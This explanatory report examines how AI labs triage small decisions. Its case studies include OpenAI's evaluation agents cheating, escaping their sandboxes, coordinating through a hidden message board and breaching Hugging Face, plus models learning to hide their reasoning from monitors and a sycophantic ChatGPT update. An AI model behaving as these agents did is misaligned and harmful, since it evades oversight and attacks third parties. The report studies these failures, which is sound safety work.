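# How frontier AI labs sort many small daily decisions and catch the consequential ones

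## Why consequential decisions are hard to pick out at an AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Everyone at the lab recognises a few decisions as important, like whether to release a new model. Far more decisions are settled by somebody in minutes, such as how to score a model's answers, which websites to allow during a test, or whether to look into an alert further. Nearly all of these small decisions are harmless, but a few matter a great deal for safety, and they are hard to pick out because they tend to look like the others.

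In the February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what a future historian of the period would be most likely to miss. Part of Amodei's answer was speed. A decision can look carefully calculated in hindsight, but whoever made it had to make "30 other decisions on the same day" without knowing which would matter. He worried that someone would walk into his office with a half-page memo and give him two minutes to choose between A and B when he had to eat lunch, and that his choice of B would turn out to be the most consequential of all. Based on the processes outsiders can observe and on what Amodei said, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, "I don't love our chances."

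The choice in Amodei's hypothetical case reached the chief executive, but most never do. Anthropic had about 2,500 staff at the time, and Amodei can hardly weigh in on every technical and product decision any more, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in little more than a year, according to *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025), a note on the engineer Calvin French-Owen's account of working there. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes French-Owen as writing that small groups start projects "without asking permission" and that the company treats each researcher as a "mini-executive". Finding the consequential decisions at such a company therefore means looking well beyond the ones its executives make.

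### What the routine choices are, and who makes them

An AI model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called its weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights in response to examples. A single training job, called a training run, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks if the model is large. Much of the early training is predicting text. Later, labs use reinforcement learning, which Chris Barber and JS Denain describe in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, after interviewing 18 people at labs and their suppliers. The model attempts a task several times, using a given set of actions such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader, usually an automatic test or another language model working from a marking scheme, scores each attempt. The training software then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule that turns an attempt into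 a score is called the reward function.

Editing a reward function is ordinary work. An engineer sees that a grader rejects correct answers over a stray space and loosens the check. If the looser check also accepts answers that only look correct, training will reinforce the behavior that produces them. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named this kind of grader gaming as a top concern, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to guard against it. Specialist startups and contractors build some of the graders, so people outside the lab make some of the choices that shape a model. Interviewees found it easier to hire experts than to check the quality of what they delivered.

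Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had an automated monitor read the reasoning and actions of a model in training on programming tasks. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests, and during training the model found two such tricks that affected nearly all of its training environments. Reasoning text is useful as evidence only while the model has no incentive to make it look good, so the technical setting that controls whether a grader can see the text also affects safety.

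Evaluations are systematic tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after release. For risky abilities, a lab runs them in a sandbox, which restricts a system's ability to affect the outside world, for example by limiting its internet access (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The lab chooses how tight to make the restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human oversight) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during evaluations. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a research environment where the rules varied by workload. Some tests were meant to have no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or the ability to install software packages. An engineer whose test fails because a package is missing has a good reason to want a looser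 setting.

Other choices need no knowledge of training. A product team may add a line to a system prompt, the instructions a company places before every user's conversation with the model. Infrastructure staff give a colleague or an agent permission to read a store of files. An engineer on call to answer alarms looks at an alert and closes it. Increasingly, the human part of a decision is approving something a model wrote. Amodei told Patel that models were already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic.

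### Sorting before anyone knows the outcome

Nobody can study all of these choices closely, so a lab has to triage them, which means quickly sorting them by how much attention each one needs. The lab can miss a consequential decision by treating it as routine, or raise a false alarm by sending a harmless one to review. It can always reduce misses by reviewing more decisions, but this creates more false alarms, which use up the same reviewers' time and patience.

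In this report, a "consequential decision" is a choice that looked routine when someone made it but had a far larger effect on safety than the attention it got would suggest. The release of a flagship model does not qualify, because everyone involved knows that it matters. Only the outcome settles whether a decision meets this definition, but reviewers have to sort decisions before the outcome is known. They therefore need features that they can check, or at least ask about, when the decision is made.

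Four properties are good candidates for identifying a consequential decision. First, it may be hard to reverse. Second, it may have wide reach, as when hundreds of training tasks share one environment and so inherit any fault in it. Third, it may weaken a safeguard. Labs rely on defence-in-depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as several independent layers of protection arranged so that the others hold if one fails. Removing a layer may do no visible harm until another fails. Fourth, the decision's effects may appear only after other people have built on it.

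In an invented example, two engineers each change a number in a settings file from 30 days to 7 to save money. One number controls how far back a team's dashboard shows test results. The other controls how long the company keeps transcripts of what its models did in training before deleting them.

| Property | Days shown on the dashboard | Days before transcripts are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | No: restore the number and the old results reappear | The number, no; the transcripts, yes |
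| Wide reach | One team's screen | Every training run in the company |
| Weakens another safeguard | No | Yes: investigators lose the record they would use to trace misbehaviour |
| Effects surface late | Someone complains within a day | Nobody misses the transcripts until an inquiry needs them, perhaps months later |

Two edits that each change a number could look nearly identical to a reviewer but differ in importance because of what else depends on the number. The engineer making the change may be the wrong person to ask about this. If the number sets how long logs are kept, for example, the investigators who use the logs know how far back they usually need to read. A triage system that looks only at the size of an edit, or at the seniority of its author, will treat the two edits alike.

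The four properties suggest that a decision is consequential, but they don't prove it. Deleting a scratch file is irreversible but trivial, and renaming a tool that everyone uses has wide reach but mostly causes complaints. Combinations are more worrying than any single property, because a fault that spreads widely and is noticed late has time to do damage in many places. Late effects are the hardest of the four to judge in advance, so reviewers can instead ask, before approving a change, how anyone would find out if it were wrong, and how soon. If nobody can answer, the change needs a closer look even when it seems harmless.

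### Why reversibility is not enough

Managers outside AI often sort decisions by the first of these properties alone. The best-known version comes from Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, in the company's letter to shareowners for 2015. He called decisions that are consequential and irreversible, or nearly so, "one-way doors", and wrote that a company should make them slowly, with a good deal of consultation. He called most decisions "two-way doors", which can be reversed if the result disappoints, so individuals or small groups with good judgement should make them quickly. Bezos was chiefly worried about large organisations that apply the slower process to everything and end up slow, timid and short of new ideas. A year later, in the Amazon letter *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" His successor, Andy Jassy, has restated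 the distinction in a more recent Amazon letter.

Much of this carries over to a lab. A researcher trying an unusual setting on a small experimental model should not have to wait for a committee, and a lab that made her wait would learn less, including about safety. But the argument depends on somebody noticing when a decision was wrong. In a shop, people often notice because customers complain or sales fall. A training change can go wrong without anyone complaining, and it may even improve the scores that people are watching.

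Suppose an engineer could undo a faulty setting in one hour, but nobody notices the fault for 100 days. By then the lab has trained models under the faulty setting, perhaps used their outputs to train further models, and drawn conclusions about safety from tests that the fault had spoiled. The quick fix only helps once someone notices the fault, and it repairs none of this earlier damage. Labs have already had accidents of this type. An error at Anthropic let graders see chains of thought that they should not have seen. Redwood Research noted in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the error affected three models and "went unnoticed for a long time". OpenAI has also disclosed accidental grading of chains of thought.

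How reversible a decision is in practice depends partly on the monitoring around it. A lab can make a decision easier to reverse without changing the decision itself, by adding a check that would expose an error within a day or two. It can also accidentally make a decision harder to reverse, when someone switches off such a check.

Bezos mentioned the reverse mistake, using the light process for one-way doors, only in a footnote. He found it less interesting because companies that habitually make it "go extinct before they get large". That may be fair for retail, but one bad decision at an AI lab can harm people outside the company, so for a lab the footnote is arguably the more important part of his advice.

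### Three ways to fail

In the transcripts example, four months after the change, investigators look for the record of a suspicious training run and find nothing. The missing record has at least three possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

Perhaps the engineer copied a settings file from another project, including the 7, and nobody noticed that this was a decision. In that case, neither better judgement nor a culture that made it easier to speak up would have helped. Redwood Research guesses that something similar explains Anthropic's accidents, though it calls this wild speculation. In its account, many groups built training environments in parallel, any of them could make the same mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. Labs can address this problem by making the choice visible, for example with a screening rule, which is a written test that decides whether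 a change must go to a fuller review.

In other cases, someone saw the decision but judged it minor. The engineer asked a colleague whether seven days was enough, and the colleague, who had never run an investigation, said it was plenty. Amodei's lunchtime choice is another example. Axios reported a third in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff judged that a security alert did not require stopping an evaluation. Making such decisions visible would not have helped, because someone had already seen them. That person lacked the relevant knowledge, the time to get it, or the habit of asking what the change might disable.

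In the remaining story someone objected and was overruled. An investigator wrote that seven days was too short, and the head of infrastructure replied that storage was over budget. Better detection would not have helped, because the lab had already detected the problem. The relevant safeguards are escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with more authority or expertise, and decision rights, the stated authority of a named person or group to make a given decision. Overruling an objection can be the right decision, since many objections are mistaken and a lab that stopped work for every one would get little done. It becomes a failure when the person overruling has no authority over the risk or never has to give a reason, or when the objection stops at the first manager who finds it inconvenient.

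From outside, the three are easy to confuse. Once the harm is known, the warning signs look obvious, and people may assume that somebody must have seen them. Amodei made a related point to Patel about history in general, that whatever actually happened "looks inevitable in retrospect". To tell a decision that nobody noticed from one that somebody noticed and allowed, an investigator needs to know what people knew at the time, which usually requires a record written before the outcome was known.

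## The Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

Labs rarely publish enough about an accident for outsiders to work out what staff knew beforehand. OpenAI's technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, released on 26 August 2026, is a partial exception. It is mostly about the agents and the software flaws they found, but a few sentences record what staff saw and decided on four occasions: in late May, on 27 June, from 5 to 7 July, and on 19 July.

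The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and that many agents shared. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up. Many of those stuck on unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they left each other messages in the package store.

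Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and used an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Separately, on 19 July, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The evaluation group METR examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board that July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

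### Late May: a team sees agents passing notes

The message board grew out of faulty training tasks. In early May, agents in two training runs needed files they could not open. On 12 May one of them left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes researchers giving the agents tasks that should have been impossible, but OpenAI writes that it did not intend to create such a task. If so, nobody noticed that leaving a file out of reach was a small decision.

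By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet from runs that forbade it. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, "an internal team observed an agent engage in message board activity" and also saw instances of the disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say how it responded. The quote mentions only one agent, so the team may not have known how many others were reading and writing on the board.

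The team's easiest option was to message the security staff, which would have taken minutes. OpenAI could also have closed the package store for a day or two while engineers separated the agents' access to it, but this would have interrupted every run that needed to install software. Pausing the training runs would have cost the most. OpenAI has published no figure for this, but labs save copies of a model as it trains, so a pause mainly wastes time on expensive chips and loses little completed work.

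Waiting proved harmful because on 11 June OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" experimental model, which had access to the package store and to the messages that earlier models had left there. The date comes from a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference, which Willison (2026) summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. METR calls the main model behind the July attack a "highly-persistent internal model", so the two are very likely the same model. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing the infrastructure around their tasks, and that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced this model.

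The late-May observation therefore had most of the properties that mark a consequential decision. One package store served many runs, the agents had already got past a safeguard, and the effects took weeks to surface. The effects were also hard to reverse, because engineers can close a hole in a package store in an afternoon without removing behavior a model learned in training. The team had about two weeks to warn whoever was preparing the June run.

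Most likely, people saw something and judged it minor, though the public record can't rule out that the team raised it and somebody else let it drop. Models in training cheat all the time, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed. People who deal with cheating every week could easily have taken the notes for one more example. The internet access is harder to excuse, because it showed that the seal on the run did not work, which is more serious than a model spoiling one task by copying an answer from an old version of a file.

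### 27 June: an alert with an explanation

A month later, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

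Two weeks before agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, responders had evidence that agents were communicating with each other and moving through the network. They probably didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the package store the day before, because OpenAI's wording suggests that responders found the evidence for this only in July.

Without that fact, the advice is easier to understand. A port sweep on an ordinary office network is a reason to worry. When it comes from a test in which researchers ask agents to hack something, it can look like part of the test, and finding the source of the alert can feel like resolving it. By tracing the sweep to ExploitGym, responders learned only who was responsible, not whether the agents were allowed to do it. They were not allowed, because each agent had its own target to attack, and that target was not OpenAI's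 internal network.

The staff could have stopped the run, let it continue while cutting the agents off from the shared store, or left everything as it was and called someone who studied the models' behaviour. Stopping an evaluation is usually less disruptive than stopping training, because an evaluation only measures the model and the lab can run it again. But it does delay the result, which matters more when a release date is close. Stopping may also have been awkward, because OpenAI has been building tools since the incident to halt evaluations across the company by type, so responders in June presumably had no quick way to do this.

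This is the clearest of the four cases in which people saw a decision and judged it minor, but it is unclear who made it. The on-call staff "advised", and OpenAI does not say whom they advised or whether that person considered overriding them. Perhaps nobody thought the decision needed an owner. Over the following week, the agents used their administrator access to run commands in the store and kept sharing credentials and results through the board.

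### 5 to 7 July: repairing the package store

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package store and it went down. Responders who investigated the next day found an account that no employee had authorised and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had a rebuilt store running, had blocked the route agents had used to gain control, and had reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

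As a response to a software flaw, this was quick and orderly. But the leaders in charge of it did not know about the message board, or at least did not grasp what it meant. Three groups each held part of the relevant knowledge.

| Group | Agents' message board | Agents' reach beyond the sandbox | Takeover of the package store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | Saw an agent using it | Saw disallowed internet access | Had not happened yet |
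| Responders, 27 June | Identified it | Knew agents were moving through the network | Apparently did not know |
| Leaders of the response, 5 to 7 July | Not apparent to them | Did not understand what it implied | Knew |

Anyone with all of this information would have seen that agents that were supposed to work alone had been cooperating for weeks, across separate runs, and had used what they shared to take over a piece of OpenAI's infrastructure. The leaders knew only about the last step, which on its own looked like a vulnerability in another company's product.

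OpenAI has not explained why the information was not passed on, but its plan for improvement suggests a possible reason: agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and recognising it can take people from several specialist teams. A research team that sees a model cheating may treat this as a training problem and fix it within the team. Security staff who see a port sweep record it as a network alert. Each team would have classified the problem correctly in its own terms, and a leader reading the security reports in July would have had no reason to look through the training team's notes from May. This explanation fits the 27 June alert less well, because the people who handled it were themselves incident responders and it was only eight days old.

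Public accounts also differ on how the messages came to be deleted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the technical report, describes the clearing of the message board as a "side effect" of rebuilding the store. In Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk, the company's response to the outage included deleting the messages. The difference may only reflect loose phrasing, but if staff deleted the messages deliberately, somebody involved in the repair knew they were there.

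Because staff treated the outage as a security fault, they asked how the intruder had got in and whether the hole was now closed. They answered that in two days. If they had taken the message board into account, they would have had to ask why the agents were doing this and whether they would try again by another route, which would have taken longer to answer. OpenAI's own table of events contains an early sign that they would try again. It lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store on 6 July, some hours after the store came online. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, an attempt succeeded. By that afternoon agents had a new message board, and the ones that set it up had been through training while the old one existed.

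The leaders could have repaired the store but kept the cybersecurity evaluations off until someone had read a sample of what the agents had been writing. They could also have resumed with an older model, or with automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company has since claimed that its newer monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

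This was probably the easiest of the four occasions to stop. The evaluations were already down, and keeping them down would have delayed them by a few more days. It was also the last decision that OpenAI's staff are known to have made about these evaluations before the attack.

For the leaders, the failure was an unnoticed decision. When they decided whether the store was safe to switch back on, they did not realise that they were also deciding whether to give a cooperating group of agents another try. But employees had noticed the behaviour twice, so for the company as a whole the failure was one of escalation. The people choosing whether to resume had not heard about the behaviour, or had not taken it in.

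### 19 July: an alert that stopped the evaluation

OpenAI missed one more hint before the final alert. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI, which had cleaned up after its own agents less than two weeks earlier, contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

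At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package store's credentials, which staff later linked to ExploitGym. At 17:37 responders began stopping the active runs, and by the next day they had blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere in the company. Between the alert and these measures, the agents had read the 956 secrets and taken control of the research cluster. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

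Responders began stopping the evaluation before anyone at OpenAI had connected it to Hugging Face, so they were not reacting to news of harm to another company. The evidence broadly resembled that of 27 June, with the same monitoring tool, evaluation and package store. OpenAI does not say why the June alert led to advice to carry on and the later one to a shutdown. The activity in July was more serious, because agents were by then inside OpenAI's cloud systems, and the takeover discovered on 5 July may have made staff less willing to accept a harmless explanation. Thin weekend staffing is a weak explanation for the earlier decisions, because 19 July was also on a weekend. It was a Sunday, while 27 June was a Saturday and 5 July was the Sunday of a holiday weekend.

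This last decision, to stop, was right but came six days after the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the three ways to fail describes it. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another copy still in use.

Stopping late was also far more expensive and disruptive than stopping early would have been. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, all "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Axios reported that the company had also delayed its Astra model. This doesn't show that OpenAI should have stopped at every earlier sign, because the comparison uses the one series of alerts known to have ended badly, and OpenAI has not published how many similar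 alerts its staff investigated that spring and found harmless. Still, the smaller steps available in May and June, such as telling the security leaders about the message board, would have been worth taking even if most such warnings were false alarms.

### "Could have" or "should have"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a companion post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". It also conceded in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident.

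Outside readers were harsher. Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* went further, saying the company "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. The security advisers at IANS Research treated the whole affair as a failure of incident response in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

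The Next Web's version goes slightly beyond the evidence. A team at OpenAI saw instances of internet access, but that does not mean the company's leaders knew about a flaw, and nothing published shows that the team understood how the agents got access. "Could have" seems fair for late May, because without hindsight a single agent leaving a note may well have looked like a curiosity. The appeal to hindsight is much weaker for 27 June, because the responders had just established that agents were moving through a network they should not have been in.

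It is hard to go beyond such judgements because OpenAI has published almost nothing about how its staff reasoned. The technical report describes what the agents did, down to the minute. It does not explain why the team in May kept its observation to itself, if it did, what grounds the on-call staff gave in June, who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether anyone argued against it. OpenAI writes that it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind and is drafting a protocol for escalating them. METR's outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the events in training that came before it.

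Outsiders have so little information that they have already put at least one of these decisions in the wrong category. Before OpenAI released its report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *What Happened* that the company "did not notice" either the message board or the internet access in May. If that were right, the remedy would have been better detection. The report later showed that a team had noticed both, so the more urgent problem is what people did with the information.

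OpenAI executives may also have overruled an earlier objection. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story and argues that OpenAI should replace its management.

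The employees' warning was about monitoring in general, and nothing in that opening suggests that they knew about the message board. But the July evaluations ran without automated monitors of the agents' reasoning. If the story is accurate, that choice was at least partly one that somebody had questioned and executives had let stand, and OpenAI's August report does not mention it. The executives may have had better reasons than the ones in the emails. More of the record may come out. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

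## Small training and product changes with large effects

OpenAI's staff knew they had decisions to make in June and July 2026 because they received alerts. Most changes to a model, a product or a test trigger no alert when someone makes them, and people find out what the change did hours, weeks or months later. Since 2025, labs have published accounts of several such changes, which involved what graders could read during training, a new component in a reward, edits to a chatbot's prompt and code, and the instructions for an automated web test.

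### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

Redwood Research counts three incidents in which Anthropic exposed a Claude model's chain of thought to the graders scoring it. The first involved Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Drawing on Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Redwood attributes it to unclear priorities. Anthropic had apparently not decided whether it wanted to keep the reasoning from graders, so the exposure may not have been a technical error. The second incident was a technical error that affected fewer than 0.01% of the training samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

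The third was a separate and much larger error. It exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes (single attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview, and it had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It occurred in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of science and engineering problems.

A grader that sees a model's reasoning can unintentionally teach the model to hide it. Suppose a model struggling with a programming task writes in its chain of thought that it will fake the test result, and then does so. A grader that sees only the finished code may give a high score, while one that also sees the reasoning gives a low score. Training then makes everything the model wrote in that attempt less likely, including its plan to fake the result. Over many attempts, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer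 faking results or by faking them without writing about it. When the honest solution is hard to find, the second option scores higher, so training may favour it. People who read the model's reasoning would then see no sign of the cheating.

OpenAI's researchers produced this result on purpose in 2025, in the same work that used a monitor to read a model's reasoning on programming tasks. When they lowered the reward for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning and kept cheating at a significant rate.

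The accidental cases are milder, because nobody had told the graders to punish bad reasoning. In an office task, a grader might only check whether a spreadsheet is correct, so the reasoning wouldn't affect the score. But a language model grader could easily mark down an attempt whose reasoning mentions a shortcut. Outsiders can't tell how often this happened in Anthropic's training.

The faulty environments got past a check that Anthropic runs before training. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the company examines environments for ways to cheat and for mismatches between the prompt's instructions and what the grader rewards. This process has caught numerous faults, but Anthropic has not measured how well it works and knows that some bad environments got through. An environment that leaks reasoning to the grader could pass both tests, since the task may be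 sound and the reward may match the prompt.

Anthropic has not said exactly how long the larger error lasted. It was present in the training of Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026, and Anthropic reported it on 7 April.

#### How cheaply could Anthropic have caught it?

Redwood Research's main complaint is that Anthropic repeated the mistake. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after noticing the smaller error in Opus 4.6, so that reasoning could not leak to graders again. It estimates that someone could have spotted the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

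The first estimate is plausible. If 8% of the inputs to graders contain reasoning that should not be there, a random sample of 100 inputs will miss the error only about once in 4,000 tries (0.92 to the power of 100). The same sample would catch the smaller error, at under 0.01%, less than 1% of the time. Redwood therefore suggests checking the most important parts of training more closely, such as the end. It also describes a test that needs no human reader, in which the lab changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt, reruns the grader, and checks whether the score changes.

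These time estimates are for one check, and they were made after everyone knew which check was missing. A lab could get hundreds of other things wrong in an environment, and spending a few hours checking for each would add up. Redwood notes that the person reading the 100 samples would have had to know that exposed reasoning was a fault. But Anthropic did know this after the first error, so the objection that the estimates rely on hindsight is a weak defence of the second error.

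Anthropic does not believe the errors pose significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but it conceded that work this careless would not be good enough for more capable models. Redwood broadly agrees about the current risk. It points out that Anthropic's case for the model's safety relies little on reading the model's reasoning, so protecting that text was not a top priority. Redwood worries more about later models, when AI systems will do much of the development work and people will have less time to check it. The core findings of Anthropic's update include a need to speed up work on reducing risk, but no specific new safeguard against this error.

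#### OpenAI's evidence that little went wrong

OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had made the same mistake with several GPT-5 models. Staff had built an automated tool to detect graders that could see a model's reasoning, and had used it to check past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts.

The company then checked whether the mistake had done any damage. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two "blind" graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. A measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Researchers retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got a similar score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning,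 all but one of which used more affected samples than any of the released models had. The properties of the reasoning that they examined did not change substantially.

OpenAI showed a draft to outside reviewers before publishing. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, if the model mentioned wanting power for itself in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 attempts in a million across the training run. (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The two kinds of grader would still agree almost always, and the monitoring score would not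 change, but the model might learn never to mention such a goal.

Whether so few attempts could matter depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. Redwood guesses that the run could have involved ten trillion tokens (pieces of words). If so, even if the reasoning swayed the grader only 1% of the time, the grader would have put pressure on the equivalent of 1.5 billion tokens, more than in almost any published research on the subject. Redwood still thinks it unlikely, with perhaps a 3% chance, that the training taught the models to suppress signs of worrying goals.

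The direct harm was therefore probably small at both companies. Other parts of training may distort reasoning text more than these accidents did, and Redwood warns against focusing only on them. The labs' main loss is that when an affected model never mentions a dangerous goal, this is now slightly weaker evidence that it has none. The same doubt can apply to later models trained on its outputs.

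### A cheerful update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had obvious effects within days, whereas the accidental grading had none that a user could see. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or lead them to take risks.

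OpenAI explained what happened in a 2 May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

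A model's reward often combines several signals, and a small change in the mix can change which answer scores higher. In the invented numbers below, the main reward signal scores a frank answer higher, while users prefer a flattering one.

| Answer | Main reward | User feedback | Mixed 80 to 20 | Mixed 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

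Training still strengthens the frank answer when user feedback has 20% of the weight, but it strengthens the flattering one at 40%. An engineer who adjusts the weight is changing one number in a settings file and has no reason to expect the model to switch from frank to flattering somewhere between those two values.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their responses with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model before release, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name.

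The people in charge of the launch knew about these doubts. They considered holding back an update with good numbers because of some testers' impressions, but decided to release it. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because the update had trained the model partly on what users approve of and the test then measured whether users approved. A flattering model would do well in both the training and the test. The testers were among the few people in the process whose judgement did not depend on user approval, so the company had reason to ask them for more detail before launching, even if it did not have reason to cancel. Its decision to go ahead is still easy to sympathise with, since a tester's feeling is hard to weigh against data from real users, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would seldom release anything.

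The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from usage and feedback that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to soften the behaviour, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and it wrote afterwards that there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

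The company promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. The first promise addresses the decision that failed. But it would have changed little for a tester who sensed a problem and couldn't name it, unless somebody also had the job of following up vague complaints.

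### Two changes to Grok

OpenAI's update went through a launch process, but a change to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bypassed xAI's own process. Grok replies publicly to users who tag it on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt for these replies to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects.

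Users noticed within hours. xAI said the next day that the edit was unauthorised, violated its policies and had bypassed its review of prompt changes. It did not name the person responsible. The company promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and began publishing the prompts.

None of the three ways to fail fits this case well. The person who made the edit had certainly noticed the decision, and there is no sign that anyone objected in advance. xAI had a rule about who could approve a change, but it worked only if employees chose to follow it, and the software let one employee ignore it.

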